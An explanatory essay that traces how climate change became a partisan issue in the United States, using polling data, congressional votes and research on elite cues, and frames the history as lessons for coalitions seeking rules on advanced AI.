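# How climate change became a partisan issue in the United States, and what AI risk coalitions can learn from it

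## What does it mean for an issue to become partisan?

Climate change is one of the issues on which the two main American parties, the centre-left Democrats and the centre-right Republicans, disagree most. Around 2008, their leaders still agreed on some climate policies. Within a few years, a person's position on climate policy predicted their party fairly well. A cause identified with one party is hard to turn into law in the United States, and newer causes may also become partisan. This could happen to the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where groups that want new rules must decide whom to hire and which politicians to seek support from.

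An issue has become partisan when Democrats and Republicans reliably give different answers to the same question about it. The usual measure is the party gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour a tax, the party gap is 30 points. The gap is easy to misread because several different changes in the public can accompany it.

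### Extreme views, sorted parties and mutual dislike

In *Polarization* (2019), the political scientist Nolan McCarty defines the term more narrowly than people use it in everyday speech, as growth in support for extreme views relative to centrist ones. This definition does not refer to parties. His example is three possible abortion policies: legal in all circumstances, legal in most but restricted in some, and illegal in all. Opinion polarizes when the two outer policies gain supporters at the expense of the middle one. If people only move from the first policy to the third, opinion has shifted in one direction but has not polarized.

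Partisan sorting means that people's views line up more closely with their party membership, whether or not overall opinion changes. Suppose there are 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and 25 people in each party favour some policy. The party gap is zero and overall support is 50%. If the parties then sort until 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans are in favour, the policy has 40 Democratic supporters and 10 Republican ones. The party gap is now 60 points, but overall support is still 50%.

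These 100 people could have reached the new numbers in more than one way. Perhaps 15 Democrats who opposed the policy became Republicans and 15 Republicans who favoured it became Democrats, without anyone changing their mind about the policy. Or the same 30 people kept their parties and changed their minds. Two ordinary polls, one before and one after, would give the same results in both cases. Only a panel survey, which interviews the same people again, can tell them apart. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at MIT, describes a panel that followed the same voters through 1992, 1994 and 1996. Most of those who sorted had kept their party and changed their views, except on abortion and among Southern Democrats. If voters mostly bring their views into line with their party, the positions party leaders take early on matter a lot for preventing a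 split.

Sorting can also happen without anyone changing their views or party, as older people with mixed loyalties die and younger, more consistent ones replace them. In *Polarization and partisan sorting*, the data scientist Downey compares sorting to sports at his middle school. In the first year, every pupil played both basketball and wrestling, so basketball players and wrestlers had the same average height. In the second year, pupils could choose. If the taller pupils choose basketball, the average heights diverge even though nobody has grown.

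*The Political Parties Have Sorted*, Morris Fiorina's essay for the Hoover Institution, uses an imaginary electorate of 300 people to distinguish sorting from polarization. The first four columns below give his numbers, and the last is calculated from them by subtraction.

| Electorate | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap in share of liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 points |
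| After polarization only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 points |
| After sorting only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 points |
| After both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives | 100 points |

Polarization removes every moderate from this electorate without changing the party gap, while sorting widens the gap to 100 points and leaves all the moderates in place. A widening party gap is therefore evidence of sorting, but it may not be evidence of extremism.

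Fiorina argues that the American public has mostly sorted and hardly polarized. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) summarises the opposing case, which Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders made in 2008. They found that between 1972 and 2004 the number of moderates fell, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans came to place themselves nearly twice as far apart, on average, on a left-right scale. The wider gap is weak evidence against Fiorina, since sorting alone can push the two averages apart. The decline in moderates is stronger evidence, although he counters that the middle has not shrunk on any fixed definition.

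Real polls seldom show a pure case. For decades the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether immigrants strengthen the country through their hard work and talents. Pew's *The Partisan Divide on Political Values Grows Even Wider* (2017) reports that 32% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans said yes in 1994, compared with 84% and 42% in 2017. The gap between the parties grew from 2 points to 42. Sorting of the kind McCarty describes, with liberals moving into one party and conservatives into the other, can explain only part of that growth. Sorting alone would have pushed the Republican figure down as the Democratic figure rose, but the Republican figure went up by 12 points. The simple average of the two parties rose from 31% to 63%, so Americans in general warmed to immigrants while the parties moved further apart.

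Immigration was part of a broader trend. Across ten questions that Pew Research Center repeated over the same years, the average party gap rose from 15 points to 36. Pew warns that this rise does not necessarily mean that either party's views became more extreme.

People can come to dislike the other party more without disagreeing with it more, so dislike needs its own measure. Political scientists call this dislike affective polarization. In the standard question, people rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract each person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. Iyengar and colleagues report that this difference grew from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, although it dipped between 2012 and 2016. It grew because people felt colder towards the other party, not because they felt warmer towards their own.

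The same review describes an experiment in which participants chose between two high school students for a college scholarship. About four in five Democrats and four in five Republicans picked the student from their own party. Even when the student from the other party had clearly better grades, participants chose that student no more than 30% of the time. A scholarship has no bearing on taxes or abortion, so policy disagreement doesn't explain the result well.

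Sorting probably increases the dislike. Fiorina imagines Democratic parents in 1964 whose daughter announces her engagement to a Republican. They would have wondered which kind, because the party then included both northeastern liberals and western conservatives. Parents today think they can tell. For campaigners, this means a party gap may open because voters dislike the people promoting a policy, and better arguments for the policy may then do little to close it.

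### Votes in Congress and answers to pollsters

Researchers measure partisanship among politicians using roll-call votes, in which Congress records how each member voted. They place members who often vote together close to one another on a left-right scale, and use the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican as a measure of how far apart the parties are. To measure partisanship among the public, researchers rely on opinion polls.

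Party divisions in Congress and among voters can differ for decades. According to McCarty, party disagreement in Congress has grown in almost every term since 1978, while voters' views aligned with their parties considerably later. He concludes that voters more plausibly reacted to politicians than the reverse. But Magazinnik notes that the most politically engaged citizens are also the most polarized, which leaves open the possibility that pressure from them came first.

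Party leaders can divide over an issue earlier and more sharply than their voters, as they did over abortion. Delegates to the parties' national conventions had begun to diverge even before the Supreme Court established a right to abortion in 1973. Among the public, Fiorina finds, Democrats and Republicans began to separate only after 1992. Respondents to a long-running survey say whether abortion should be legal in each of six circumstances, from danger to the woman's health to a married woman who wants no more children. Fiorina reads the 2012 Democratic platform as equivalent to accepting all six and the Republican platform as equivalent to accepting none, a gap of six between the parties' convention delegates. Ordinary Democrats accepted about 4.5 on average and ordinary Republicans about 3.5.

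The opposite happened during the Vietnam War. Public support for the war fell while much of the political leadership still backed it, so a poll would have shown a conflict that did not yet appear in congressional votes.

Roll-call votes can also misrepresent what politicians believe. McCarty cites the political scientist Frances Lee, who argues that when either party could win the next majority, members vote as a team to help their side and hurt the other. The parties can then oppose each other on a bill even if few of their members object to its content. Roll-call votes are also a late indicator for a new issue, because there is no record until legislators vote on it.

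### What moves a party gap

Four more terms describe how a partisan gap can open. An elite cue is a statement or vote by a party's leaders that shows ordinary people where the party stands. Most citizens have little time to study energy markets or machine learning, so a cue from a trusted politician is a quick substitute for research. Iyengar and colleagues observe that people receive these cues almost constantly because American campaigns last so long.

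An identity signal is a view, word or purchase that tells others which political group a person belongs to. Party differences extend beyond policy to matters such as where people want to live. In the 2017 Pew surveys, 65% of Republicans preferred a community of large, widely spaced houses, while 61% of Democrats preferred smaller houses within walking distance of shops and schools. Such a preference becomes a signal once other people use it to guess how someone votes, and a person who then changes their mind risks looking disloyal.

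A funding network consists of donors, foundations and companies, and the think tanks, advocacy groups and campaigns they pay for. These funders can spread a cue more widely by paying for research, advertising and election campaigns that repeat it.

Salience, the amount of attention voters and politicians give an issue, helps explain why sorting stays incomplete. In 2012, more than one in five strong Republicans told interviewers that abortion should always be a matter of personal choice, contradicting their party's platform. Fiorina suggests they could stay in the party partly because most Americans care much less about abortion than activists do. A low-salience issue can therefore show a small party gap because few voters have noticed where their party stands, and that gap may widen the first time party leaders argue loudly about the issue.

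### How a minority party can stop a law

The term "AI risk coalition" loosely refers to the researchers, policy groups, donors and politicians who work together for rules against severe harm from advanced AI. They don't have to agree on anything else. To get a federal law, they have to get a bill through the House and Senate and past the president. A party that lost the last election can often still block it.

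A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, 51 votes can pass a bill, but most bills first need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate. Senators who withhold that agreement are using the filibuster. Until the 1970s, ending debate took two-thirds of senators (Michigan Public, 2026). The 60-vote rule does not apply to a few kinds of business, including judicial nominations and budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass certain tax and spending measures. A bill requiring AI companies to test their systems for dangerous capabilities would probably not qualify for reconciliation, because its purpose is not budgetary.

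Even a party that controls both chambers and the presidency can get stuck at this point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Republicans Don’t Need Cloture to Overcome SAVE America Act Filibuster* (2026) reports that the House passed the SAVE America Act, a Republican elections bill, by 218 votes to 213 in February 2026, and that President Trump declared it his top priority. Democratic senators opposed it. Six months later, Roll Call's *The not so secret filibuster society* (2026) described the filibuster as intact and the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, as scornful of the president's claim that he had the votes.

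The Democrats will also lack the votes to end debate on most Senate bills. They won the November 2026 midterms but will hold 56 seats in the new Congress, by the count in The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell*, so they will need at least four Republicans. They could change the rule by a simple majority, but Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that they disagree about whether to do so. Even if they abolished the filibuster, the Republican president could veto their bills, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) therefore concludes that even the most sweeping change to the filibuster might have no effect until 2029, when the next president takes office.

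Presidents who cannot get a bill through Congress often act alone, through executive orders or rules written by federal agencies. A new president can revoke an order with a signature, and an agency under new leadership can rewrite a rule, though more slowly. A statute is harder to reverse, because repealing it, like passing it, usually takes 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

Senators also have personal reasons not to cross party lines. An opinion piece in The New Republic predicts that any Republican who supplies the Democrats' sixtieth vote will face a well-financed challenger in the next primary, where the party's own voters choose its candidate. Its examples are health-insurance subsidies and the minimum wage, on which the parties took opposite sides long ago. A challenger would have much less to campaign on if the subject were one where Republican and Democratic voters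 still hold similar views.

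## How divided were the parties on climate in 2008, and what happened next?

In 2008 both presidential candidates promised a mandatory limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Jaffe wrote in *Melting the Polarization Around Climate Change Politics* (2018) that leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed that year on what the research implied, and that the split came afterwards. This describes the two candidates well but Republicans in Congress poorly. It also leaves out voters. By then, Republican and Democratic voters were more than 30 percentage points apart on whether global warming had begun.

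### Republican presidents and early climate policy

Environmental protection used to be a fairly bipartisan cause. In *Climate-Change Views*, an essay for the polling company Gallup, the sociologist Riley Dunlap recalls that the Republican president Richard Nixon worked with a Democratic Congress on several of the country's main environmental laws and then signed them.

Ronald Reagan, elected in 1980 on a promise of smaller government, still supported some international environmental rules. According to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, the Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and Reagan praised it as a monumental achievement. His administration was also the main architect of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. In 1992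 his Republican successor, George H. W. Bush, backed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which countries still negotiate about emissions. The Senate approved it without recording individual votes, as it usually does when the result is not in doubt.

Dunlap and AI Impacts disagree about when Republicans began to turn against environmental protection. Dunlap starts with the Reagan administration, which described environmental regulation as a burden on the economy, though he notes that Democrats in Congress had cast somewhat more pro-environmental votes than Republicans since 1970. AI Impacts puts the change after 1990. Both may be partly right, since Reagan cut domestic programmes but supported treaties. One of his cuts hit a new centre for climate research, and Al Gore, then a young Democratic congressman, led hearings against the cut. Gore kept working on climate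 change for decades, so the country's best-known climate advocate was a Democratic politician.

The public was less divided than Congress. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on the environment.

### The 1993 energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol

Bill Clinton became president in 1993 with Gore as his vice president. One of Clinton's first proposals was a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The BTU tax applied whether or not producing the energy released carbon dioxide, so it was not a carbon tax, though people sometimes remember it as one. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants would have had to pay it, with exemptions for solar, wind and geothermal plants. Other industries asked for exemptions too, and each one the administration granted made the tax less useful and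 encouraged the next industry to ask. Congress eventually settled for a much weaker tax on gasoline.

AI Impacts reports that supporting the BTU tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 midterms, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. The tax was only one cause of the Republican victory. Gun owners had also organised against a ban on assault weapons, and the Republican leader Newt Gingrich ran a single national campaign instead of hundreds of local ones.

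Under the new majority, Republican committee chairs held fewer hearings on climate change and invited similar numbers of mainstream climate scientists and sceptics to them. McCright and Dunlap (2011) call this an all-out assault on climate science in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*. The two sociologists openly criticise the conservative movement, but voting records also show the parties diverging. Dunlap describes the difference between their environmental votes as modest before 1994, noticeable after it and a chasm by 2008.

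The parties could still unite against a climate policy. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 to declare that it would not support a treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. President George W. Bush later often cited that vote. In December 1997, negotiators in Kyoto, Japan, were close to failure when Gore flew in to rescue the talks. The agreement they reached, the Kyoto Protocol, set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds majority.

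The administration had campaigned for the treaty all autumn, and conservative think tanks had campaigned against it. Surveys from before and after the debate found almost no change in Americans' overall views on climate change, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it. This was the first clear sign of partisan sorting among voters on the issue.

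### How voters separated between 1997 and 2008

Gallup regularly asks Americans when they think the effects of global warming will begin, and one possible answer is that they already have. In 1997, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose that answer. *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap 2008) reports that by March 2008, 76% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans did, a gap of 35 points. McCright and Dunlap's later analysis of the same 2008 poll puts Republicans at 42% and the gap at 33 points.

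Most of the change on this question came from Democrats, whose figure rose by 30 points in eleven years while the Republican figure fell by about 5. On other questions, Republicans changed more. The share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming rose from 34% to 59%, while the Democratic share fell from 23% to 18%. So it depends partly on the question whether Democrats seem to have taken up climate change or Republicans seem to have rejected it.

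The share of Republicans who said that most scientists believed global warming was occurring rose from 39% in 1997 to 56% in 2008, even as fewer Republicans believed that it had begun. Unawareness of the science therefore does not fully explain the decline in belief.

McCright and Dunlap tested whether other differences between the parties' voters could explain the trend. They combined ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, each with about 1,000 adults. They then held constant age, gender, race, income, education, church attendance and sympathy for the environmental movement, and tested whether the link between party and opinion grew stronger over the years. It did so for all four opinions they examined: that warming had begun, that humans were the main cause, that it was worth a great deal of worry, and that it would threaten the respondent's way of life. Their results imply that, among otherwise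 similar people, a Democrat's odds of saying that warming had begun were about 1.2 times a Republican's in 2001 and about 4.6 times in 2010. (Odds are the chance of giving an answer divided by the chance of not giving it.)

The parties were further apart among college graduates than among people without a degree. Across the decade, 79% of Democrats with a college degree said that warming had begun, compared with 59% of those without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 45% and 40%. Republicans who said they understood global warming very well were less likely to think it had begun (37%) than those who claimed to understand it less well (44%). McCright and Dunlap attribute this to each side trusting different politicians and news outlets. But people rated their own understanding, so the measure may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

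Because Gallup interviewed a new sample each year, its polls can't separate voters who changed their minds from voters who changed parties.

### McCain's plan and his party's platform

The Republican nominee in 2008, Senator John McCain of Arizona, was unusual in his party for wanting to limit emissions. He had been introducing bills to do so since 2003 with Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut senator who was then a Democrat, but none had passed. In May 2008, at a wind-power company in Oregon, McCain promised to send Congress a cap-and-trade plan if he won (McCain (2008), in *Remarks at the Vestas Training Facility in Portland, Oregon*).

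Under cap-and-trade, the government sets a limit on total emissions and issues permits that add up to it. Companies need a permit for every tonne they emit, and they can buy and sell permits among themselves. Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tonnes a year, and the government gives each of them 80 permits. The first plant can cut its emissions for $10 a tonne and the second for $50. If each plant cuts 20 tonnes, the total cost is $1,200. With trading, the first plant can cut 40 tonnes for $400 and sell its 20 spare permits to the second for $30 each. Emissions fall by the same 40 tonnes at a third of the cost, and both plants are better off than without the trade. The government lowers the limit over time.

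McCain presented the idea as conservative, saying it would reward inventors and companies instead of imposing new taxes and orders on them. He pointed out that the United States had already used such a market to reduce the pollution that causes acid rain. His limit would have returned emissions to their 2005 level by 2012 and their 1990 level by 2020, and cut them to at least 60% below the 1990 level by 2050. Companies could also have met part of their obligation by paying farmers and others outside the system to reduce or store emissions.

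His Democratic opponent, Barack Obama, also wanted a mandatory cap, with a deeper cut by 2050. In *GOP vs. Dems*, the journalist Sharon Begley quotes Dunlap and McCright, who judged at the time that McCain's views were much closer to Obama's than to those of almost all Republicans in Congress.

That spring, Gingrich and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, sat together on a sofa in front of the Capitol for a television advertisement. They said that they disagreed about many things but agreed that the country had to act on climate change. A group founded by Gore paid for the advertisement. Gingrich had left office nine years earlier and neither of them endorsed a particular policy, though the advertisement is often cited as an example of the lost consensus. In 2011, while running for president, Gingrich called it the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

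The Republican platform, which delegates adopt at the party's convention, is better evidence of where the party stood. The New Republic's *GOP Platform On The "Risk" Of Climate Change* noted that the 2008 platform was the first to recognise that man-made carbon emissions might be contributing to climate change. But the delegates left out the mandatory cap that McCain, their own candidate, supported. They warned that "empowering Washington" would cause economic pain, according to a news report of September 2008. The party promised instead to expand nuclear power and support new clean-coal technology, and it opposed Democratic efforts to block new coal-fired power plants.

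Republican voters were not moving towards McCain's position on climate either. In a 2008 Pew survey cited by Discover (2008), 49% of Republicans said there was evidence that the earth was getting warmer, down 13 points from January 2007. That spring, Dunlap wondered whether McCain would change their minds during the campaign. He and McCright thought a McCain victory offered the best chance of winning over sceptics. Science News' *(Political) party animals* added that Republicans might become more entrenched if Obama won and pushed for costly climate policies.

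### The 2009 bill and the 2010 election

Obama won, and Democrats increased their majorities in both chambers. In June 2009 the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, often called Waxman-Markey after its two Democratic sponsors. Its cap would have cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The bill would also have required renewable sources and efficiency gains to meet 20% of the country's electricity demand by 2020. It was the first bill with an economy-wide cap to pass either chamber, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*.

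The House passed the climate bill by 219 votes to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists 211 Democrats and 8 Republicans in favour, and 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans against. About 83% of the Democrats who voted supported the bill, compared with about 5% of the Republicans, a gap of 78 points. The bill would have failed 211 to 220 if the eight Republicans had voted with their party.

The bill never reached a vote in the Senate. Democrats and their allies briefly held 60 seats there, enough to end a filibuster, but several Democrats from coal and industrial states opposed a cap on emissions. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on the bill in July 2010 because he lacked the votes. That autumn Joe Manchin, the Democratic candidate for Senate in West Virginia, ran an advertisement in which he shot a copy of the bill with a rifle.

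In early 2009, conservative activists formed the Tea Party to protest against government spending, taxes and Obama's health-care plan. McCright and Dunlap write that its rise and the Republican Party's move to the right made scepticism about climate change a litmus test for the party's candidates in 2010. Wealthy donors helped the movement grow, though how much difference they made is disputed. In November 2010, the Republicans gained 63 seats and took control of the House. Unemployment was close to 10% and the new health-care law was unpopular with conservatives, so the result can't be attributed to the climate bill alone.

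The new majority closed the House committee on global warming, which Democrats had created in 2007. In April 2011 the House voted 255 to 172 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from regulating greenhouse gases, but the bill never became law.

### Who moved first

The table lists party leaders' positions and the shares of Democrats and Republicans who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The 1997 figures come from Dunlap, those for 2001 to 2010 from McCright and Dunlap, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Dashes mark years with no figure in these sources. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures, so some are one percentage point larger or smaller than the difference between the rounded shares.

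| Year | Party leaders | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, backs the UN climate treaty, and the Senate approves it | – | – | – |
| 1994 | Republicans win the House, and the parties' environmental votes begin to diverge sharply | – | – | – |
| 1997 | Senators of both parties reject Kyoto's approach, 95 to 0; the Democratic administration accepts the treaty | 46% | 47% | 1 point |
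| 2001 | President George W. Bush, a Republican, abandons Kyoto | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2005 | McCain reintroduces his cap-and-trade bill | 64% | 41% | 22 points |
| 2008 | Both nominees back cap-and-trade; the Republican platform leaves it out | 76% | 42% | 33 points |
| 2009 | Eight House Republicans vote for cap-and-trade and 168 against | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 2010 | The bill dies in the Senate, and Republicans gain 63 House seats | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
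| 2012 | Republicans drop global warming from their platform's list of concerns | – | – | – |
| 2022 | Democrats pass the Inflation Reduction Act without Republican votes | – | – | – |
| 2026 | The Trump administration weakens federal climate rules | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Members of Congress began dividing along party lines on climate in 1994, and voters followed in the late 1990s. The Republican Party's presidential nominee and platform changed last, so judging by the two candidates in 2008 would have understated the division. This order fits the idea that voters take cues from politicians but doesn't prove it, since something else could have moved both.

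Gallup conducts this survey every March, so the 2009 poll came three months before the House vote and within weeks of the first Tea Party protests. By then, Republican belief had fallen by about 11 points in a year, the largest annual change for either party in the series. Polls of this size are noisy, and Dunlap treats a five-point change as too small to be meaningful, but 11 points is probably more than noise. Over that year, the Republican nominee had campaigned for a cap and lost to a Democrat who also wanted one.

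Sorting alone cannot explain what happened next. The share of all Americans who said that warming had begun fell from 61% in 2008 to 50% in 2010, so some people must have changed their minds. The share among Democrats also fell, by about 6 points, which is hard to attribute to cues from Republican politicians.

### From the 2012 platform to the 2026 rollbacks

By 2012 the Republican Party's official position matched its votes in Congress. The 2008 platform had a long section on climate change, but in 2012 global warming had disappeared from the party's list of concerns, according to a Washington Post comparison summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *GOP Platform Highlights the Party's Abrupt Shift on Energy, Climate*. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, noted that the 2012 platform also called on Congress to stop the EPA from issuing further greenhouse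 gas rules. Scientific American's *Republican Platform Rejects Paris Climate Agreement* (2016) reported that the 2016 delegates rejected the Paris agreement, in which nearly every country had promised to limit its emissions. They also opposed any price on carbon, such as the one McCain's plan would have created.

Presidents then reversed one another. Obama joined the Paris agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined it and Trump left it again.

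When Democrats next controlled Congress and the presidency, they gave up on capping emissions. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 instead offered roughly $370 billion for clean energy and other climate measures, much of it in tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars and factories. Because these were tax and spending measures, Democrats could pass them through budget reconciliation, which avoids a filibuster. The Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Kamala Harris cast the deciding vote. Manchin, who had shot a copy of the 2009 bill in a campaign ad, voted for the act. No Republican in either chamber did, whereas eight House Republicans had voted for the 2009 bill.

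Reconciliation also made the act easier to undo, because a repeal did not need 60 senators either. In July 2025 a Republican Congress used the same procedure to repeal part of it, again by a single vote in the Senate and with no Democratic support. The new law ended the tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, but it kept support for nuclear power and carbon capture.

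The Trump administration has also rewritten federal rules. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. The administration has also weakened fuel-efficiency standards and limits on power-plant emissions, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Some of the policies it has reversed are older than Biden's presidency, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). It is also withdrawing from the UN Framework Convention, the treaty that a Republican president backed in 1992, and from the IPCC, which Reagan's administration helped to create. The Los Angeles Times' *The Earth keeps getting hotter* (2026) names both among the bodies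 affected.

In Gallup's poll of March 2026, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. This 54-point gap is 13 points wider than in 2010, almost entirely because the Democratic share rose. The poll sampled only 1,000 people, with a margin of error of 4 points overall (Miami Herald, 2026) and a larger one for each party alone.

Republicans have moved much further on the cause of warming. In 2001, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats blamed human pollution more than natural changes. Now 28% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats do, a gap of 62 points. Only 6% of Republicans worry a great deal about climate change, the lowest share Gallup has recorded.

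Pew asks a question closer to policy, whether the federal government is doing too little about climate change. In March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 56 points. The gap has been at least 51 points under presidents of both parties since Pew began asking in 2018.

Republicans don't all think alike, however. In the same survey, 54% supported American participation in international efforts on climate change. Among Republicans under 30, 48% said the government was doing too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. If younger Republicans keep their views, the partisan gap could narrow slowly as they replace older ones. But Pew has found similar age differences before, and younger Republicans may adopt the views of older ones as they age.

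## Did voters follow their party's leaders?

Many voters probably followed their party's leaders on climate change, and they also reacted against the other party's leaders. But a recession, voters changing parties, or politicians giving in to voters could each have produced similar poll results.

### How a cue reaches a voter

In February 2015 James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, took a snowball out of a plastic bag and tossed it across the chamber. He said people kept hearing that 2014 had been the warmest year on record, yet it was very cold outside. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) recounts the reaction. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, replied with satellite maps and told senators they could believe every major American scientific society or "the Senator with the snowball".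 The Washington Post's editorial board called the speech a national embarrassment, while presenters on the conservative channel Fox News complimented Inhofe on the snowball.

Someone watching the news that week would have learned more about which party believed what than about the climate. With an elite cue, a leader takes a position, journalists report it along with the leader's party, and people who notice the party label use it as a shortcut in forming their own opinion. A Republican who trusts Inhofe may come to share his doubts, which researchers call in-party cue-taking. A Democrat who dislikes him may become surer that the planet is warming, which they call out-party cue-taking. Grist, an environmental news site, describes the same two responses to President Trump's jokes about cold weather, with supporters able to adopt the belief they hear in the jokes and critics able to reject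 it.

If voters take cues from party leaders, their opinions should change after the leaders' messages change. The change should be largest among people who follow political news, because people who ignore it miss the cues.

### Democratic messages and Republican doubt

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, looked for the first of these patterns in the country as a whole. To measure scepticism about climate change, they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into one series, with quarterly values from 2001 to 2014 and yearly values from 1986 to 2014. They had to combine polls because pollsters ask different questions at irregular intervals. To measure the cues, they ran an automated content analysis, using software to search thousands of news stories for references to politicians and the positions those politicians take.

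The news carried the Democratic position much more often and more clearly than the Republican one. The same researchers give the figures in *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank. From the 1990s on, 90 to 100% of messages from Democratic leaders endorsed climate science or action to limit warming. Republican messages were mixed. Under President George W. Bush, fewer than 20% cast doubt on the science. In Barack Obama's second term, more than 40% rejected either the science or policies to limit warming. At times Democratic leaders appeared in more than half of all climate stories, while the Republican share had fallen below 10% by the end of the period. Al Gore alone appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out.

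Merkley and Stecula then used a Granger test to compare the timing of cues and opinion. The test shows whether past cues improve a forecast of opinion that is based on past opinion alone. Suppose past Republican scepticism gives a forecast of 40% for the next quarter. If scepticism regularly turns out higher than forecast after quarters with many Democratic messages, those messages help to predict it. Democratic cues did come before changes in Republican scepticism, which counts against the idea that Democrats only spoke up once scepticism had already risen.

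A Granger test can't establish that one series caused the other, because a third event may affect one quickly and the other slowly. A new climate bill, for example, might prompt Democrats to give speeches at once and lead Republicans to worry about energy prices months later. The speeches would then predict Republicans' scepticism without causing it. The quarterly series is also only 56 quarters long, and national totals can't show whether the people who heard the messages were the ones who changed their minds.

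An experiment avoids these problems because it assigns messages at random. Merkley and Stecula recruited 3,000 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and varied the party cues they saw. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science expressed more doubt about the science. The participants were not a random sample of Americans, and the experiment measured what they said shortly afterwards, so the effect could be smaller or briefer in everyday life. But the result supports the paper's main claim, that voters move away from the positions of the other party's leaders as well as following their own.

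In their essay, the two researchers go further and call clear signals from Democratic leaders, not Republican ones, the likeliest explanation for climate denial among Republicans. This is harder to accept, partly because Fox News, as they acknowledge, disputed the scientific consensus far more than other outlets did. When a Fox presenter mocked Gore, a count of politicians in the news would record a Democrat, but a Republican viewer would have heard a conservative telling them what to think of him. The count also covers only what reached the news, so it leaves out less prominent signals, such as the votes of the 168 House Republicans who opposed the 2009 climate bill.

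### People who say they understand the issue

In an earlier paper, *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Each asked how much people worried about the same six problems: polluted rivers and lakes, polluted drinking water, air pollution, toxic waste, the loss of rainforests and global warming. She scored each answer from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal) and added up each person's scores, for a total of 0 to 18. She then estimated how much party and ideology affected the total among people of the same age, education, income, race and gender.

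| Poll | Average score out of 18 | Predicted difference between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican | Share of variation explained by all traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 13.75 | 1.03 points | 2% |
| 2000 | 14.25 | 2.13 points | 5% |
| 2010 | 11.84 | 4.46 points | 16% |

The political difference roughly doubled in each decade. By 2010 it was almost five times the 0.91-point difference between otherwise similar men and women. Even so, party, ideology and the other traits together explained less than a sixth of the variation in people's scores.

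Guber also divided the 2010 respondents by how well they said they understood global warming. Democrats who claimed a good understanding worried about it far more than other Democrats, while Republicans who claimed a good understanding worried markedly less than other Republicans. She concludes that party sorting occurs only as people learn about an issue and become familiar with the cues attached to it. McCright and Dunlap found the same pattern, but both studies relied on people to rate their own understanding. A single poll also can't show whether learning changed people's views, since Republicans who already doubted global warming may have gone on to read more about it.

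An earlier study found the opposite. Jon Krosnick and his colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the 1997 debate over the Kyoto Protocol and found the most sorting among people who said they knew little about global warming. The two findings may describe different stages. In 1997 party leaders' cues were fairly new, and people without firm views could change their minds most easily. By 2010 anyone who followed politics had heard those cues for more than a decade.

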